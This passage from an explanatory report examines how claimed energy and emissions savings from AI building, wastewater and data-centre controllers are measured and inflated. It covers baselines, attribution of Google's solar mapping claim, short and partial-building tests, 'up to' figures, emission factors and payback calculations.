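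Volunteers differ from everyone else in ways that affect the saving. Some employ a keen energy manager who would have cut consumption anyway. Others sign up after an unusually high bill. If our office normally used 950 MWh and reached 1,000 only because a valve stuck for a month, its use would fall back to 950 the next year even without AI. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Randomly choosing which volunteers get the AI removes this effect, whereas a control group of offices with normal bills doesn't. The result then holds only for volunteers.

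Choosing which sites to report after seeing the results exaggerates savings even more. Imagine that a controller saves exactly 2 per cent of the energy used in each of 100 buildings, but unrelated changes scatter the measured savings with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. If the seller publishes only the ten best results, their average will be close to 11 per cent, even if every measurement is honest. A reader should therefore ask how many sites there were and who decided which ones to report.

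The Hawthorne effect is the change in people's behaviour when they know they are being studied. A caretaker who expects a visit from the research team may close windows and fix radiators that he had ignored for years. This saves energy, but the saving comes from the attention rather than the software, and will probably fade when the visits stop. To account for this, researchers can visit the control buildings just as often, or keep reading the meters long after the study ends.

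### Google's solar mapping claim

Attribution, or deciding how much of a saving is due to the AI, is hardest when the AI only assists something else that lowers emissions. For example, Google's Solar API uses machine learning to turn aerial images into models that show each roof's size, angle and shade. Installers use it to plan rooftop solar and quote prices without visiting the house.

In its 2025 report, Google estimated that panels its partners installed with the service in the United States in 2024 enabled "around 6 million metric tons of lifetime GHG emissions reductions". Joshi quotes Google as calling this saving "around 6,000 times greater than the approximately 1,000 metric tonnes" caused by the service's computing that year.

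Google (2025) explained the calculation on its sustainability website. It counted the buildings for which someone had used the Solar API and a local authority had issued a solar permit shortly afterwards. It assumed an average installation size for each state, estimated the electricity the panels would generate over 25 years, and multiplied this by the emissions rate of the power plants they would displace in each hour. Google calls the result "likely conservative" because its permit data cover only about 300 American jurisdictions and it did not extrapolate to the rest. It also says that it lacks precise information about what people did and that no independent third party has verified the figures.

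Joshi objects to the numerator, because the 6 Mt are all the emissions that the panels avoid, not just the part due to the mapping tool. Google's published method doesn't exclude homes that would have got panels without the tool. Google says that "in certain cases" it may weight an estimate by how significant its contribution was, but not whether it did so here. Gaps in the permit data make the count of installations too low, while crediting the tool with every installation makes its share too high, and nobody knows which error is larger.

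Joshi's summary wrongly describes the 6 Mt as reductions in 2024. Google put the reductions in 2024 at 0.6 Mt, including those from panels installed since 2022. Dividing that by the 1,000 tonnes gives a ratio of 600. One argument for the lifetime figure is that the installer designs the system once and the panels then run for decades. But that figure is a forecast, and Benedini and colleagues advise against using lifetime forecasts in marketing for digital products.

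How much of the 6 Mt is due to the tool depends on what installers and homeowners would have done without it. An installer could have climbed onto the roof with a tape measure or used another firm's images. Google reports that its customers turn more enquiries into sales and get from proposal to permit faster, and the head of OpenSolar, which makes design software for installers, credits Google's data with speeding up sales. That is a good reason to think the effect is above zero, but it doesn't give a number. We can still work out what different answers would imply:

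- If 5 per cent of the installations would not have happened without the tool, it avoided 0.3 Mt and the ratio is 300.
- If it caused no extra installations but brought each one forward by three months, the gain is roughly 1 per cent of the panels' 25-year output. That is 0.06 Mt and a ratio of 60.
- If it caused only one installation in 6,000, it just covers its own footprint.

The service therefore very likely avoids more emissions than it causes, at least for the computing that Google counted, but the figure of 6,000 has no support. Google could estimate the true share by comparing the number of solar permits in areas its maps had just begun to cover with the number in similar areas not yet covered.

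Another approach is to divide the saving among everyone who contributed. Otherwise the panel maker, the installer, the lender and Google could each claim the same 6 Mt. Bieser and colleagues mention sharing by cost as one option. If the software made up a thousandth of the price of an installation, Google's share would be 6,000 tonnes and the ratio 6. This avoids double counting but does not measure what the tool changed, because a tool's effect on a decision need not match its price. The ITU advises against numerical shares and prefers a description of what each party contributed. Bieser and colleagues also report the view that companies should leave out services in which digital technology plays only a minor role.

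Stricter rules would probably exclude the solar claim. *A reporting statement for corporate mitigation intervention impacts* (GHG Management Institute, 2026) recognises only actions that depart significantly from business as usual, come at a significant cost to the company, and have a short and direct causal chain. The chain from a Google roof model to a coal plant burning less coal includes an installer, a homeowner, often a lender, and a permit office.

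Google has since changed the claim. Its *AI for sustainability* page puts the reduction at over 1.3 Mt in the United States in 2025, and gives neither a lifetime total nor a ratio. This figure is not directly comparable with the 0.6 Mt for 2024, because it includes installations back to 2020 instead of 2022, and Google estimated the early years' installations from past conversion rates instead of counting permits. The figures have still not been independently verified. According to The Heart of Tech, the 2026 report does compare emissions from computing with a saving for the contrail forecasts, at 380 tCO2e against about 3,000. The ratio is about eight, and the calculation compares the flights with modelled routes that would have cost the airline least.

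### When a technology becomes standard practice

A baseline without the technology gets harder to imagine as more people adopt it. Bieser and colleagues cite a 2020 recommendation by Coroamă and others that companies should make no claims about avoided emissions once a technology has become mainstream. By then, few buildings without the technology are left to compare with, and those that remain are unusual.

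A seller's savings claim is about what its own product changes. Once every office has an AI controller, a customer who doesn't buy from this seller buys from a competitor, so the baseline is the competitor's controller. One could reasonably object that a controller that saves 31 MWh a year keeps saving that much no matter how many other buildings have one, and that consumption would rise if the owner switched it off. That saving is measured against having no controller, though, and this customer would otherwise have bought the competitor's.

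Benedini and colleagues turn this into a rule that doesn't require deciding what counts as mainstream. Each year's baseline includes the previous year's level of use. In their example, customers of an invented video-meeting company spent 50 billion minutes on its service in 2022 and 60 billion in 2023. For the first 50 billion, the company may claim a saving only if its service emits less than the average competitor's. To claim any saving for the other 10 billion, it must show that the calls replaced something, such as commuting.

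The rule gives too little credit to a product that has to keep working every year to deliver its saving, because most of the credit ends after the first year. But it is a useful check on totals that run for many years. For example, a homeowner whom Google's tool persuaded to buy solar panels in 2020 might well have bought them by 2025 anyway, as panels became more common in the neighbourhood. Google still counts that home's full output in its 2025 figure.

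## Savings measured in operation

An operator can switch an AI controller off one day and on the next, which isn't possible with insulation or a new boiler. This allows a comparison of the same building with and without the controller, with the same tenants and nearly the same weather. Few published tests take full advantage of this, and the reported savings often depend as much on the design of the test as on the software.

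### Alternating days in two cooling plants

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used the on-off method in two trials with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building management systems. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the controller, which learns from the results of its own actions which ones use the least energy. It ran the chiller plant, the machinery that makes cold water for air conditioning, on a university campus and in a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes it chose up to twelve settings, including water temperatures and which equipment to run.

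Each trial lasted three months, with the AI and Trane's own rule-based controller running on alternate days. Luo and colleagues discarded the two hours after each handover, grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and how much cooling the buildings needed, and compared the two controllers only within each group. Under AI control, the cooling systems used 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other.

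This was a demanding comparison because engineers had tuned the rule-based controllers while preparing the plants for AI. Luo and colleagues expect larger savings against an average plant, though part of those savings would come from the tuning.

Both percentages cover only the chiller plant, not the fans that move air through the buildings. Luo and colleagues give detailed results for one site, where the trial ran from July to November. The AI saved most in cool weather and when demand was low, so savings over a full year in a hot climate might be smaller. Google and Trane staff ran both trials. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts them as two live field experiments, not as evidence of a broad and lasting rollout.

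### What 206 building tests add up to

Most field tests of advanced building control use a different method, model predictive control. The software forecasts the weather and the building's response over the next hours, plans the cheapest way to keep people comfortable, carries out the first step and plans again. Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, reviewed every peer-reviewed field test of either method that they knew of. They found 206 tests in 104 papers, and only 23 of the tests used reinforcement learning. Two-thirds of the papers on predictive control described the building with simple linear equations. Sellers of neural-network controllers who cite this literature are therefore mostly citing results from another method.

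Khabbazi and colleagues judged 71 per cent of the papers unreliable as a source of savings estimates, and removed tests for four reasons:

- In 54 tests, researchers had compared a real building under the new controller with a computer simulation of the old one. Errors in such simulations are often as large as the 10 to 20 per cent that advanced control typically saves. Researchers also adjust the simulations by hand, which can inflate the baseline without anyone intending it.
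- Another 70 covered only a small part of a building, or a building of less than 100 square metres.
- A further 13 lasted less than a week.
- The papers on 16 tests described the method too incompletely to judge.

The 53 remaining tests show average savings in heating and cooling energy of 15 per cent in commercial buildings and 22 per cent in homes. Energy bills for heating and cooling fell by 13 and 16 per cent respectively. These averages give long tests more weight. If a one-week test shows a saving of 40 per cent and a one-year test shows 10 per cent, the plain average is 25 per cent, but the duration-weighted average is under 11 per cent.

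Short tests overstate a controller's savings because walls, floors and furniture store heat. If the AI takes over a warm building in winter and lets it cool for three days, some of the heat that keeps people comfortable comes out of the walls, and the old controller has to replace that heat after the test ends. In homes, average cost savings were 57 per cent in tests shorter than a week and 22 per cent in longer ones.

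Even the filtered averages are probably somewhat high, because some disappointing trials may never have been published. The 53 results range from a loss of 0.4 per cent to a saving of 60.4 per cent, and so many small tests would probably include a few clear losses if all were published. Only 9 per cent of the papers gave a confidence interval, the range within which the true saving plausibly lies.

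The measured saving also depends heavily on the old controller. At an Oak Ridge National Laboratory test building in Tennessee, researchers replaced conventional control with sequences from Guideline 36, a set of standard rules published by the engineering society ASHRAE. *Energy Performance Evaluation of the ASHRAE Guideline 36 Control* reports that average hourly energy use for heating, cooling and ventilation fell by 45 per cent, without any machine learning. An AI controller would have appeared to save a lot of energy if it had been compared with that building's original settings.

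### When a test covers one room or one floor

In commercial buildings, energy savings averaged 27 per cent in tests of a few rooms or a single floor, compared with 13 per cent in tests of whole buildings. At least some of the gap arises because heat moves through walls and floors. If the AI lets a meeting room cool down, warmth flows in from the offices next door, and their radiators use more energy to replace it. A researcher who meters only the meeting room records the saving but misses the extra energy used next door.

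Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, worked out the size of this error. When energy prices change slowly and the controlled zone has one neighbouring zone, it is

overstatement ÷ true saving = α₁₂ ÷ α₁₀

where α₁₂ is the heat that flows between the two zones for each degree of temperature difference, and α₁₀ is the heat that flows between the controlled zone and the outdoors. Good outer walls and thin partitions make the error larger. A room with no outside wall can't save anything by running cooler, because every unit of heat it does without comes from its neighbours.

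Their example is a simulated building during a five-day cold snap in Indiana, with advanced control in a quarter of the floor area. Heating that quarter costs $8.34 instead of $10.17, an apparent saving of 18 per cent, but heating the rest costs $31.70 instead of $30.49. The whole building therefore saves $0.62 on a bill of $40.66, or 1.5 per cent. The partitions pass twice as much heat per degree as the controlled zone's outer walls, so the formula gives an overstatement of twice the true saving, close to the simulated $1.21.

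In *Adjacent Heat Transfer Effects Can Bias Savings Estimates When Controlling Only Part* (2026), the same two researchers simulated a two-storey house over a whole winter, with predictive control on the ground floor only. Under a time-of-day electricity tariff, the ground floor appears to save $103, but the whole house saves $62. Under a flat tariff, the ground floor appears to save $83, or 27 per cent of its heating cost, but the whole house saves $29, or 3 per cent. The error is smaller under the time-of-day tariff because part of the saving comes from heating when electricity is cheap, which lowers the bill for the whole house. Claims about energy or emissions resemble the flat-tariff case, because at a single price the money saved is proportional to the kilowatt-hours saved.

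These simulations assume perfect weather forecasts, so they show how large the effect can be, not how large it was in any real test. The effect is still relevant to much of the published evidence. In 46 of the 80 papers on commercial buildings, control covered only part of the building, and none of these papers explicitly corrected the savings for heat from neighbouring rooms. Researchers can avoid the problem by metering the whole building.

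### Wastewater treatment

Sewage plants blow air into tanks so that bacteria can break down the waste. This aeration takes roughly half of a plant's electricity. Conventional controllers follow fixed thresholds and often supply too much air, because operators face worse consequences for breaching water quality limits than for wasting power.

PureControl, a French start-up, sells software that keeps a computer model of a plant up to date. The software takes in sensor readings about every fifteen minutes, along with laboratory samples, weather forecasts and electricity prices, and sets when and how hard the blowers run. The water company Veolia uses it at nearly 200 plants. *AI and Climate Change: How can AI Address the Energy Efficiency Objectives* (Abitbol, Aghion and colleagues, 2026) analyses about 15 of these plants, in partnership with both companies.

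The researchers used unplanned interruptions as a natural experiment. The AI occasionally fails, and the plant temporarily returns to its old rules. If the failure is unrelated to conditions at the plant, the hours just before and after it differ only in whether the AI is in control. They also plan to compare plants that adopted the software early with plants still waiting for it, allowing for weather and season. In the preliminary results, plants used nearly 10 per cent less electricity on days when the AI was in full control than on days when it had no control.

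The design is better than a comparison of one year with the next, such as the one behind the Stockholm schools figure, but it has two weak points. Some interruptions may be related to conditions at the plant. A broken internet connection has nothing to do with the sewage, but a storm that floods a sensor also changes how much air the tanks need. Operators can also take control, and they may do so on difficult days, leaving the AI with the easy ones. Abitbol and colleagues found larger savings on days when the AI ran for longer. They attribute this to the extra time it has to shift and adjust the aeration, but easier days could produce the same pattern. They say they have so far tested the result only under restrictive assumptions.

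The saving on days of full AI control is larger than the saving over a year, because the AI does not run all the time. At one plant, it was active for only 36 per cent of 15 September, shortly after its introduction. If the AI saves about 10 per cent of a plant's electricity on days of full control, but runs fully on six days out of ten and is off on the others, the plant saves about 6 per cent overall.

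Abitbol and colleagues estimate that the software uses less than 1 per cent of the electricity it saves, which implies a savings-to-footprint ratio above 100. A few plants need new equipment before the AI can control them. In the worst of these cases, the equipment's life-cycle emissions are 30 to 45 per cent of the emissions saved, and the ratio drops to between two and three.

### Data-centre cooling

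The most detailed recent measurements come from a commercial data centre in China. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller trained on the centre's past operating records, so that it did not have to experiment on live servers. The controller set the fan speeds and water valves of the units that blow chilled air into the server rooms. In 2024 it ran for more than 2,000 hours in two rooms without breaking any temperature limits.

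Zhan and colleagues divided the electricity used by the cooling units by the electricity used by the servers, to allow for changes in computing load. On 5 and 6 May, under the conventional controllers, this ratio was about 4.4 per cent in one room and 6.0 per cent in the other. Over the next three days, when the AI controlled some of the units and server loads were similar, the ratio was 14 to 18 per cent lower. The largest reduction in the paper, 21 per cent, comes from a November run in which the AI controlled all the units. Zhan and colleagues attribute the larger reduction to the greater number of units under AI control, which is plausible, but they compared November with the two days in May, and the season may have helped.

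They also ran the AI for fourteen days in June and the conventional controllers for the following fourteen. The AI used less cooling energy at every level of server load. Alternating between the two systems would have been more convincing, because the weather or the incoming water temperature could have changed between the two fortnights.

Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reports that a pilot begun in 2021 in one of the company's data-centre regions cut the energy used by supply fans by 20 per cent and water use by 4 per cent. Meta compared the airflow the AI chose with the airflow the old system would have set, and noted that airflow savings convert easily into fan energy savings. It described no control group. Fan power rises with the cube of fan speed, so slowing the fans by only about 7 per cent would cut their power by 20 per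 cent. The old system may therefore have been running them only slightly too fast.

The best-known figure has the least published support. Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, announced that machine learning had cut the energy Google used for cooling by "up to 40 percent". Engineers tested the system at a live data centre by turning the neural networks' recommended settings on and off. Evans and Gao's graph of one typical test day shows energy use falling when the recommendations came on and rising when they stopped. This is a sound kind of test, but they did not say how many days the test covered or what the weather was like. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes later objections from critics that the claim lacked peer review and that others could not reproduce it.

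### Vehicles and traffic lights

Measured fuel savings are harder to find in transport. *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a fuel saving of 8 to 10 per cent for ORION, the software that plans delivery routes for the parcel company UPS. The researchers did not measure this saving but took it from another publication as an input for a model of the American economy.

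Traffic engineers usually measure travel time and calculate fuel use. In Pittsburgh, Stephen Smith and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University timed cars driving through nine junctions before and after the installation of Surtrac, a system of signals that respond to traffic. They reported in 2013 that journeys took about a quarter less time, and they used a formula to estimate that emissions fell by about a fifth. Google's Green Light figures are also based on calculated fuel use. Shorter queues save fuel, so it is believable that these systems reduce emissions, but these studies cannot support a particular percentage for the fuel or emissions saving.

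### A percentage of a subsystem

A saving in one part of a site becomes a saving for the whole site only after multiplication by that part's share:

whole-site saving = subsystem saving × subsystem's share of site energy

DeepMind's 40 per cent saving was in cooling energy, and people overstate it when they don't convert it to a share of the data centre's total energy. Data-centre operators measure efficiency by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the building's total energy use divided by that of its computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.12, cooling, power losses and other overhead add 12 per cent to the computing energy. Evans and Gao equated their 40 per cent cut in cooling energy with a 15 per cent cut in this overhead. That would lower a PUE of 1.12 to 1.102, so the data centre would use 1.6 per cent less energy for the same computing.

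eWeek's *Google Uses AI to Save Energy in Its Data Centers* reports the 15 per cent as a cut in "overall energy usage". Cutting overhead could not save that much at a PUE of 1.12, because all the overhead, including cooling, is only 10.7 per cent of total energy use.

The saving at the Chinese data centre is easy to overstate in the same way. It was about 1 per cent of the electricity used in the room, because the AI controlled only the air-cooling units, which used 4 to 6 per cent as much electricity as the servers. The AI did not control the chillers and cooling towers that make the cold water, and it tended to open the water valves slightly wider, which may have given the chillers a little more work. Zhan and colleagues write that cooling takes 30 to 40 per cent of a typical data centre's energy and that their method saves 14 to 21 per cent "in the DC cooling system". Multiplying these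 figures gives a saving of 4 to 8 per cent for the whole site, which is too high because the 14 to 21 per cent applies only to the air-cooling units.

| Saving in the subsystem | Subsystem's share of the whole | Saving in the whole |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of data-centre cooling (DeepMind, assuming a PUE of 1.12) | 4% of the site | 1.6% |
| 14–18% of air-cooling units (Zhan and colleagues, May tests) | 4–6% of the server room | under 1% |
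| 15% of commercial heating and cooling (Khabbazi and colleagues) | about 57% of building energy | about 9% |
| 20% of aeration (PureControl, if all savings come from aeration) | about 50% of the plant | 10% |

The 57 per cent is a worldwide average for homes and commercial buildings together, and the figure for an office full of computers may be much lower. The last row reverses the calculation. Abitbol and colleagues reported their result for the whole plant, but a less careful seller could have advertised it as 20 per cent.

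Engineers can use subsystem percentages to judge how well a controller runs its subsystem, but these figures are misleading when a company multiplies them by the energy use of a whole building or sector.

### "Up to" figures

A saving of "up to" some percentage describes the best site, day or hour. *Prime Time for Model-Predictive Control*, by Pritoni, Kim and colleagues, summarises four field projects that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory ran in California between 2022 and 2025. The abstract reports cuts in energy costs of "up to 80 %". In the results, costs fell by 50 to 70 per cent in one house, about 10 per cent in six small commercial buildings, 50 to 60 per cent in one large office building and about 10 per cent at a university campus. The 80 per cent in the results is the cut in electricity demand during six expensive hours of the day.

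The average saving over the nine sites is about 21 per cent, using the middle of each range. The campus has a 5,000-ton chiller plant and probably uses far more energy than the other sites, so an average weighted by energy would be closer to 10 per cent. All these figures are percentages of the controlled equipment's costs, which the researchers calculated with electricity prices invented for the tests. In the office building, much of the saving came from stopping the old system from heating and cooling at the same time, and few owners can count on finding such a large fault.

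An "up to" figure also tends to grow with the number of customers, even if the product stays the same. If measured savings average 10 per cent, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across sites, the best of ten sites will typically show about 18 per cent, the best of a hundred about 23 and the best of a thousand about 26. A seller with a thousand customers can honestly advertise "up to 26 per cent", but the next customer should expect 10 per cent.

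Papers sometimes report a typical range alongside a maximum. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Building Energy Management Control Systems* gives annual energy savings of 8 to 19 per cent and carbon reductions of "up to 40%" in the same sentence. Only the range is useful for planning, and a buyer given only an "up to" figure should ask for the median.

### Predicted and measured savings

A realisation rate is the measured saving divided by the predicted saving. The best evidence on these rates comes from ordinary efficiency measures, which economists have studied on a much larger scale than AI control.

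Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram (2018), in *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?*, studied a US government programme that insulates the homes of low-income families and replaces their furnaces. In a sample of about 30,000 Michigan households, they randomly chose some to receive encouragement and help with applying, then compared the energy bills of the two groups. The upgrades cut energy use by 10 to 20 per cent, but the engineering model behind the programme had predicted more than three times as much, so the realisation rate was below one third. The researchers found no significant rise in indoor temperatures, so warmer rooms do not seem to explain the shortfall.

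Burlig, Knittel and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning from Schools about Energy Efficiency*, examined upgrades in Californian schools. They trained a machine-learning model on each school's earlier electricity data to estimate what it would have used without the upgrade. Consumption fell by about 3 per cent, which was 24 per cent of the saving engineers had predicted. Lighting, heating and cooling upgrades did better but still saved less than half the predicted amount.

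Smart thermostats are closer to AI control, and their results are worse. In *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies*, Brandon, Clapp and colleagues (2022) ran two field experiments that randomly assigned smart thermostats to households. Over 18 months, they found little evidence that the thermostats affected electricity or gas use. Engineering estimates had assumed that people would keep the efficient settings, but many people changed them.

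Measured energy savings in homes and schools have typically been a quarter to a third of those predicted; half is a good result, and zero is possible. No comparable study covers AI controllers, but there are reasons to expect a similar problem. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, reports that simplified assumptions about occupancy or computing load inflate simulation results, and that researchers who forecast energy use accurately rarely check how much energy the forecast saves. However, a software company can measure its product's savings within weeks and correct its predictions more easily than an insulation programme can.

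A cautious buyer could therefore count on a quarter to a half of a simulated saving until the seller shows how its past predictions compared with meter readings. A simulated saving of 20 per cent would then count as 5 to 10 per cent. Applying the same reduction to a saving measured in a whole-building trial with a sound comparison would understate the result.

For homes, the review by Khabbazi and colleagues reports savings of 22 per cent, while Brandon and colleagues found savings near zero for smart thermostats. The products and circumstances differed. The 22 per cent comes from only nine papers, in which researchers installed the controllers and usually had good reason to monitor them closely. Brandon and colleagues tested a device that ordinary households used as they liked, so their result is the better guide for a mass-market product.

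### Savings that the controlled studies support

| Application | Supported saving | Percentage of what | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial buildings | 9–15% | Chiller-plant energy, or all heating and cooling energy | Few sites, mostly run by developers or researchers |
| Homes | 0–22% | Household energy for the zero, heating and cooling energy for the 22% | Result depends on how much users intervene |
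| Wastewater plants | Just under 10% | Plant electricity on days of full AI control | Preliminary, about 15 plants |
| Data centres | 14–18% | Energy of the air-cooling units, under 1% of the room's electricity | One site, no alternating schedule |
| Vehicle routing and traffic lights | No figure | Fuel | Fuel calculated instead of measured |

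## Converting saved energy into tonnes and money

A saving in kilowatt-hours (kWh) becomes a saving in emissions when someone multiplies it by an emission factor, the emissions per unit of energy:

avoided emissions = energy saved × emission factor

Burning a megawatt-hour of gas releases about 0.2 tonnes of CO2 anywhere, so the emissions factor for a gas boiler is easy to find. Electricity comes from many plants whose output changes by the hour, so saving a megawatt-hour can avoid almost no CO2 or close to a tonne. The choice of factor can therefore change the claimed emissions saving more than any improvement in the software.

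### Average and marginal factors

The average factor is a grid's total emissions divided by its total output. The marginal factor covers only the plants that respond when demand changes. If a grid gets 70 per cent of its electricity from nuclear and hydropower, with no emissions, and 30 per cent from gas plants that emit 0.4 tonnes per MWh, its average factor is 0.12 tonnes per MWh. But when demand falls slightly, the grid operator turns down a gas plant, because gas costs more to run, so the marginal factor is 0.4. If an AI controller saves 100 MWh on this grid, the avoided emissions are 12 tonnes using the average factor and 40 tonnes using the marginal factor.

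The marginal factor can also be lower than the average factor. On a sunny afternoon when solar farms produce more than the power lines can carry, saving a megawatt-hour means another megawatt-hour of solar power goes to waste. The marginal factor is then zero, even if coal supplies most of the grid's electricity over the year.

A claim about avoided emissions describes what a change caused, so in principle it should use the marginal factor. The average factor assigns each customer a share of a grid's emissions, which suits a company's yearly emissions report. It is still a defensible approximation for a saving if the seller discloses its use, because average factors are public for nearly every country, while analysts have to infer marginal ones from market data or models.

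How long the saving lasts matters too. The plants that turn down today make up the operating margin. If demand stays lower for years, companies also build fewer plants or close old ones sooner, and this effect is the build margin. Analysts often combine the two:

marginal factor = w × operating margin + (1 − w) × build margin

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. If the operating margin is a gas plant at 0.4 tonnes, the build margin is mostly wind at 0.1 and each has half the weight, the factor is 0.25 and the 100 MWh avoid 25 tonnes. A trial of a few months justifies the operating margin alone. A controller that will run for ten years needs some of the build margin, and nobody has an agreed value for the weight.

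### Hourly and annual factors

An hourly calculation adds up the saving hour by hour:

avoided emissions = Σ (energy saved in hour h × emission factor in hour h)

A single annual emission factor gives the same answer as hourly factors if the saving is the same in every hour, as with a fan that runs a little slower all year, or if the factor hardly changes. It is misleading when the saving falls mostly in clean hours or mostly in dirty ones, and it cannot capture any emissions the AI saves by moving consumption from one hour to another.

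The GHG Protocol, which writes the most widely used rules for corporate emissions reports, asked for views on a formula that multiplies electricity by marginal emission rates. Its summary of the replies, *Consequential Electricity Sector Emissions Impacts* (2026), reports that 63 per cent of the 133 respondents who answered thought the formula inappropriate for electricity projects. Many objected to the burden of collecting hourly data, and others objected that the formula ignored the emissions that new consumption causes. Supporters said that rates specific to a time and place describe real grids better than annual averages. Respondents also warned that different methods often produce very different results, and a few doubted that a marginal plant exists. Because respondents disagreed so much, a careful seller would publish results calculated with both an average and a marginal factor.

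The seller should use the same emissions factor for the savings and the footprint in a savings-to-footprint ratio. Under the "market-based" method, a company that buys renewable electricity may report its electricity emissions as zero. If an AI company counted its data centres that way but its customers' savings at the local grid's factor, its ratio would rise enormously without any change in how power plants ran. The GHG Protocol has proposed that companies match such purchases to their consumption by hour and location, but most of the feedback was negative, according to Trellis' *What's next for the GHG Protocol's Scope 2 overhaul*.

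### From Stockholm to Boston

The Stockholm schools study shows how much the factor can matter. Paccou and Roussilhe compared the schools' energy use in 2019, before the AI system, with 2023, and converted the difference with average factors:

| | Energy saved (MWh) | Factor (kg CO2e per MWh) | Avoided emissions (tCO2e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| District heating | 2,388 | 46 | 109.9 |
| Electricity | 3,527 | 42.3 | 149.3 |
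| Total | 5,915 | | 259.2 |

After subtracting 8.5 tonnes for the AI system and its effects on equipment, they arrived at 250.65 tonnes.

Paccou and Roussilhe rightly used the same emission factor, 46 kg, for both years, which leaves only the effect of lower consumption. Stockholm's heating network became cleaner over those years, and its factor fell from 61 to 46 kg. If they had multiplied each year's heat by that year's factor, the calculated fall in heating emissions would have been about 1,260 tonnes, more than eleven times their figure, and they would have credited the AI with the heating company's work.

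They then calculated that the same system could save 1,765.88 tonnes a year in Boston, about seven times as much. The study covered no schools there, and the calculation keeps the Stockholm kilowatt-hours and changes only the emission factor. Paccou gave the same explanation for the gap in an interview for Spaces4Learning's *Layering AI into HVAC Systems Shows Reduction in Carbon Emissions* (2025): about 96 per cent of Sweden's electricity comes from low-carbon sources, and Boston's supply is more carbon-intensive.

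Paccou and Roussilhe did not publish the Boston calculation, but we can reconstruct it. Multiplying all 5,915 MWh by 300 kg per MWh and subtracting the same 8.5 tonnes gives 1,766 tonnes, so they seem to have applied a single factor to both electricity and heat. If Boston's schools heat with gas, at about 200 kg per MWh, the total falls to roughly 1,530 tonnes, or six times the Stockholm figure.

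Marginal factors could shrink the gap much further. Sweden exports electricity, so a kilowatt-hour saved in a Stockholm school may replace one from a gas or coal plant abroad. Paccou and Roussilhe left out the effect on the grid because it would have needed a separate study. If saved electricity avoided 200 kg per MWh in Stockholm and 400 kg in Boston, and Boston heated with gas, the savings would be about 810 and 1,880 tonnes, making Boston's only 2.3 times as large. These two factors are invented, but they are at least as plausible as the assumption that Swedish demand affects only Swedish power plants.

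The energy saving might not transfer either. Boston has hotter summers and its schools have different equipment, so the controller could save more or less there. The Boston figure is an estimate of the emissions that Stockholm's energy saving would avoid on Boston's grid, and it holds only while that grid stays the same. Because grids change, 79 per cent of those who answered the GHG Protocol's question on this preferred to recalculate a project's effect every year instead of reporting a lifetime total at the start.

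### What a saved kilowatt-hour is worth

The simplest way to convert an energy saving into money is to multiply it by the price of energy, but even this can go badly wrong. Schneider Electric's *Upptäck hur artificiell intelligens revolutionerar energihantering inom utbildningssektorn*, the Swedish download page for the Stockholm study, advertises savings of €29.4 million a year. In the study, €29.4 million is the school owner's entire energy bill, for 250 GWh. That is about €118 per MWh, so the 5,915 MWh the schools saved were worth roughly €0.7 million, and the advertised figure is about 42 times too high.

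Even €0.7 million is approximate, because part of an energy bill does not fall when consumption does. A business typically pays a fixed charge, a price per kWh that may change with the time of day, and often a charge for its highest demand in the month. An AI controller can lower the peak charge without saving energy by starting the chillers one after another instead of all at once. If it takes 10 kW off the monthly peak and the grid company charges €8 per kW a month, the owner saves €960 a year. But a single failure on a hot afternoon can set a new peak and cancel that month's saving.

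Reduced maintenance and avoided breakdowns are harder to value, because someone has to estimate how many failures would have happened without the AI, which is the baseline problem again, and what each would have cost. Paccou and Roussilhe looked for a maintenance saving in Stockholm, because better-regulated rooms might bring fewer complaints and fewer technician visits. The technicians' average daily driving distance stayed at about 40 km, so the researchers counted no saving.

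Dividing the money saved by the energy saved is a quick way to check how much of the money comes from electricity. NVIDIA's *Sustainable Computing* gives savings in dollars and gigawatt-hours for three uses of its chips: $19 million and 37 GWh for engineering simulations, nearly $125 million and 10 GWh for data analysis, and $900 million and 215 GWh for visual effects. That is about $0.50, $12.50 and $4.20 per kWh. At 10 cents per kWh, electricity would account for about a fifth of the first saving, 1 per cent of the second and 2 per cent of the third. The rest must come chiefly from buying and running fewer machines. That money may really be saved, but it is not evidence of a large saving in energy.

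According to the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), existing uses of AI can cut energy costs in energy-intensive industries by "3 to 10 percentage points". The accompanying chart, however, shows percentage cuts in energy costs, part of which come from using less material. If energy makes up 30 per cent of a steelmaker's costs, a 5 per cent cut in its energy bill lowers the cost of steel by 1.5 per cent, not by five percentage points.

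### How long the system takes to pay for itself

The payback period is the time until the savings have covered the initial cost:

payback period = initial cost ÷ (yearly savings − yearly costs)

The owner of the hypothetical office from the section on baselines pays €8,000 for sensors and for connecting the AI to the heating system, then €1,500 a year for the licence. Energy costs €100 per MWh.

| Baseline | Saving (MWh a year) | Saving after licence (€ a year) | Payback |
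|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's consumption | 100 | 8,500 | 11 months |
| Adjusted for weather | 60 | 4,500 | 1.8 years |
| Similar untreated buildings | 31 | 1,600 | 5 years |
| Retuned ordinary controller | 15 | 0 | Never |

The saving in the third row is less than a third of that in the first, but the payback takes more than five times as long because the licence costs the same however little the software saves. If only €80 of the €100 falls with consumption, the payback in the third row lengthens from 5 years to about 8. If the full €100 falls with consumption and a lower monthly peak saves another €960, the payback shortens to about 3 years.

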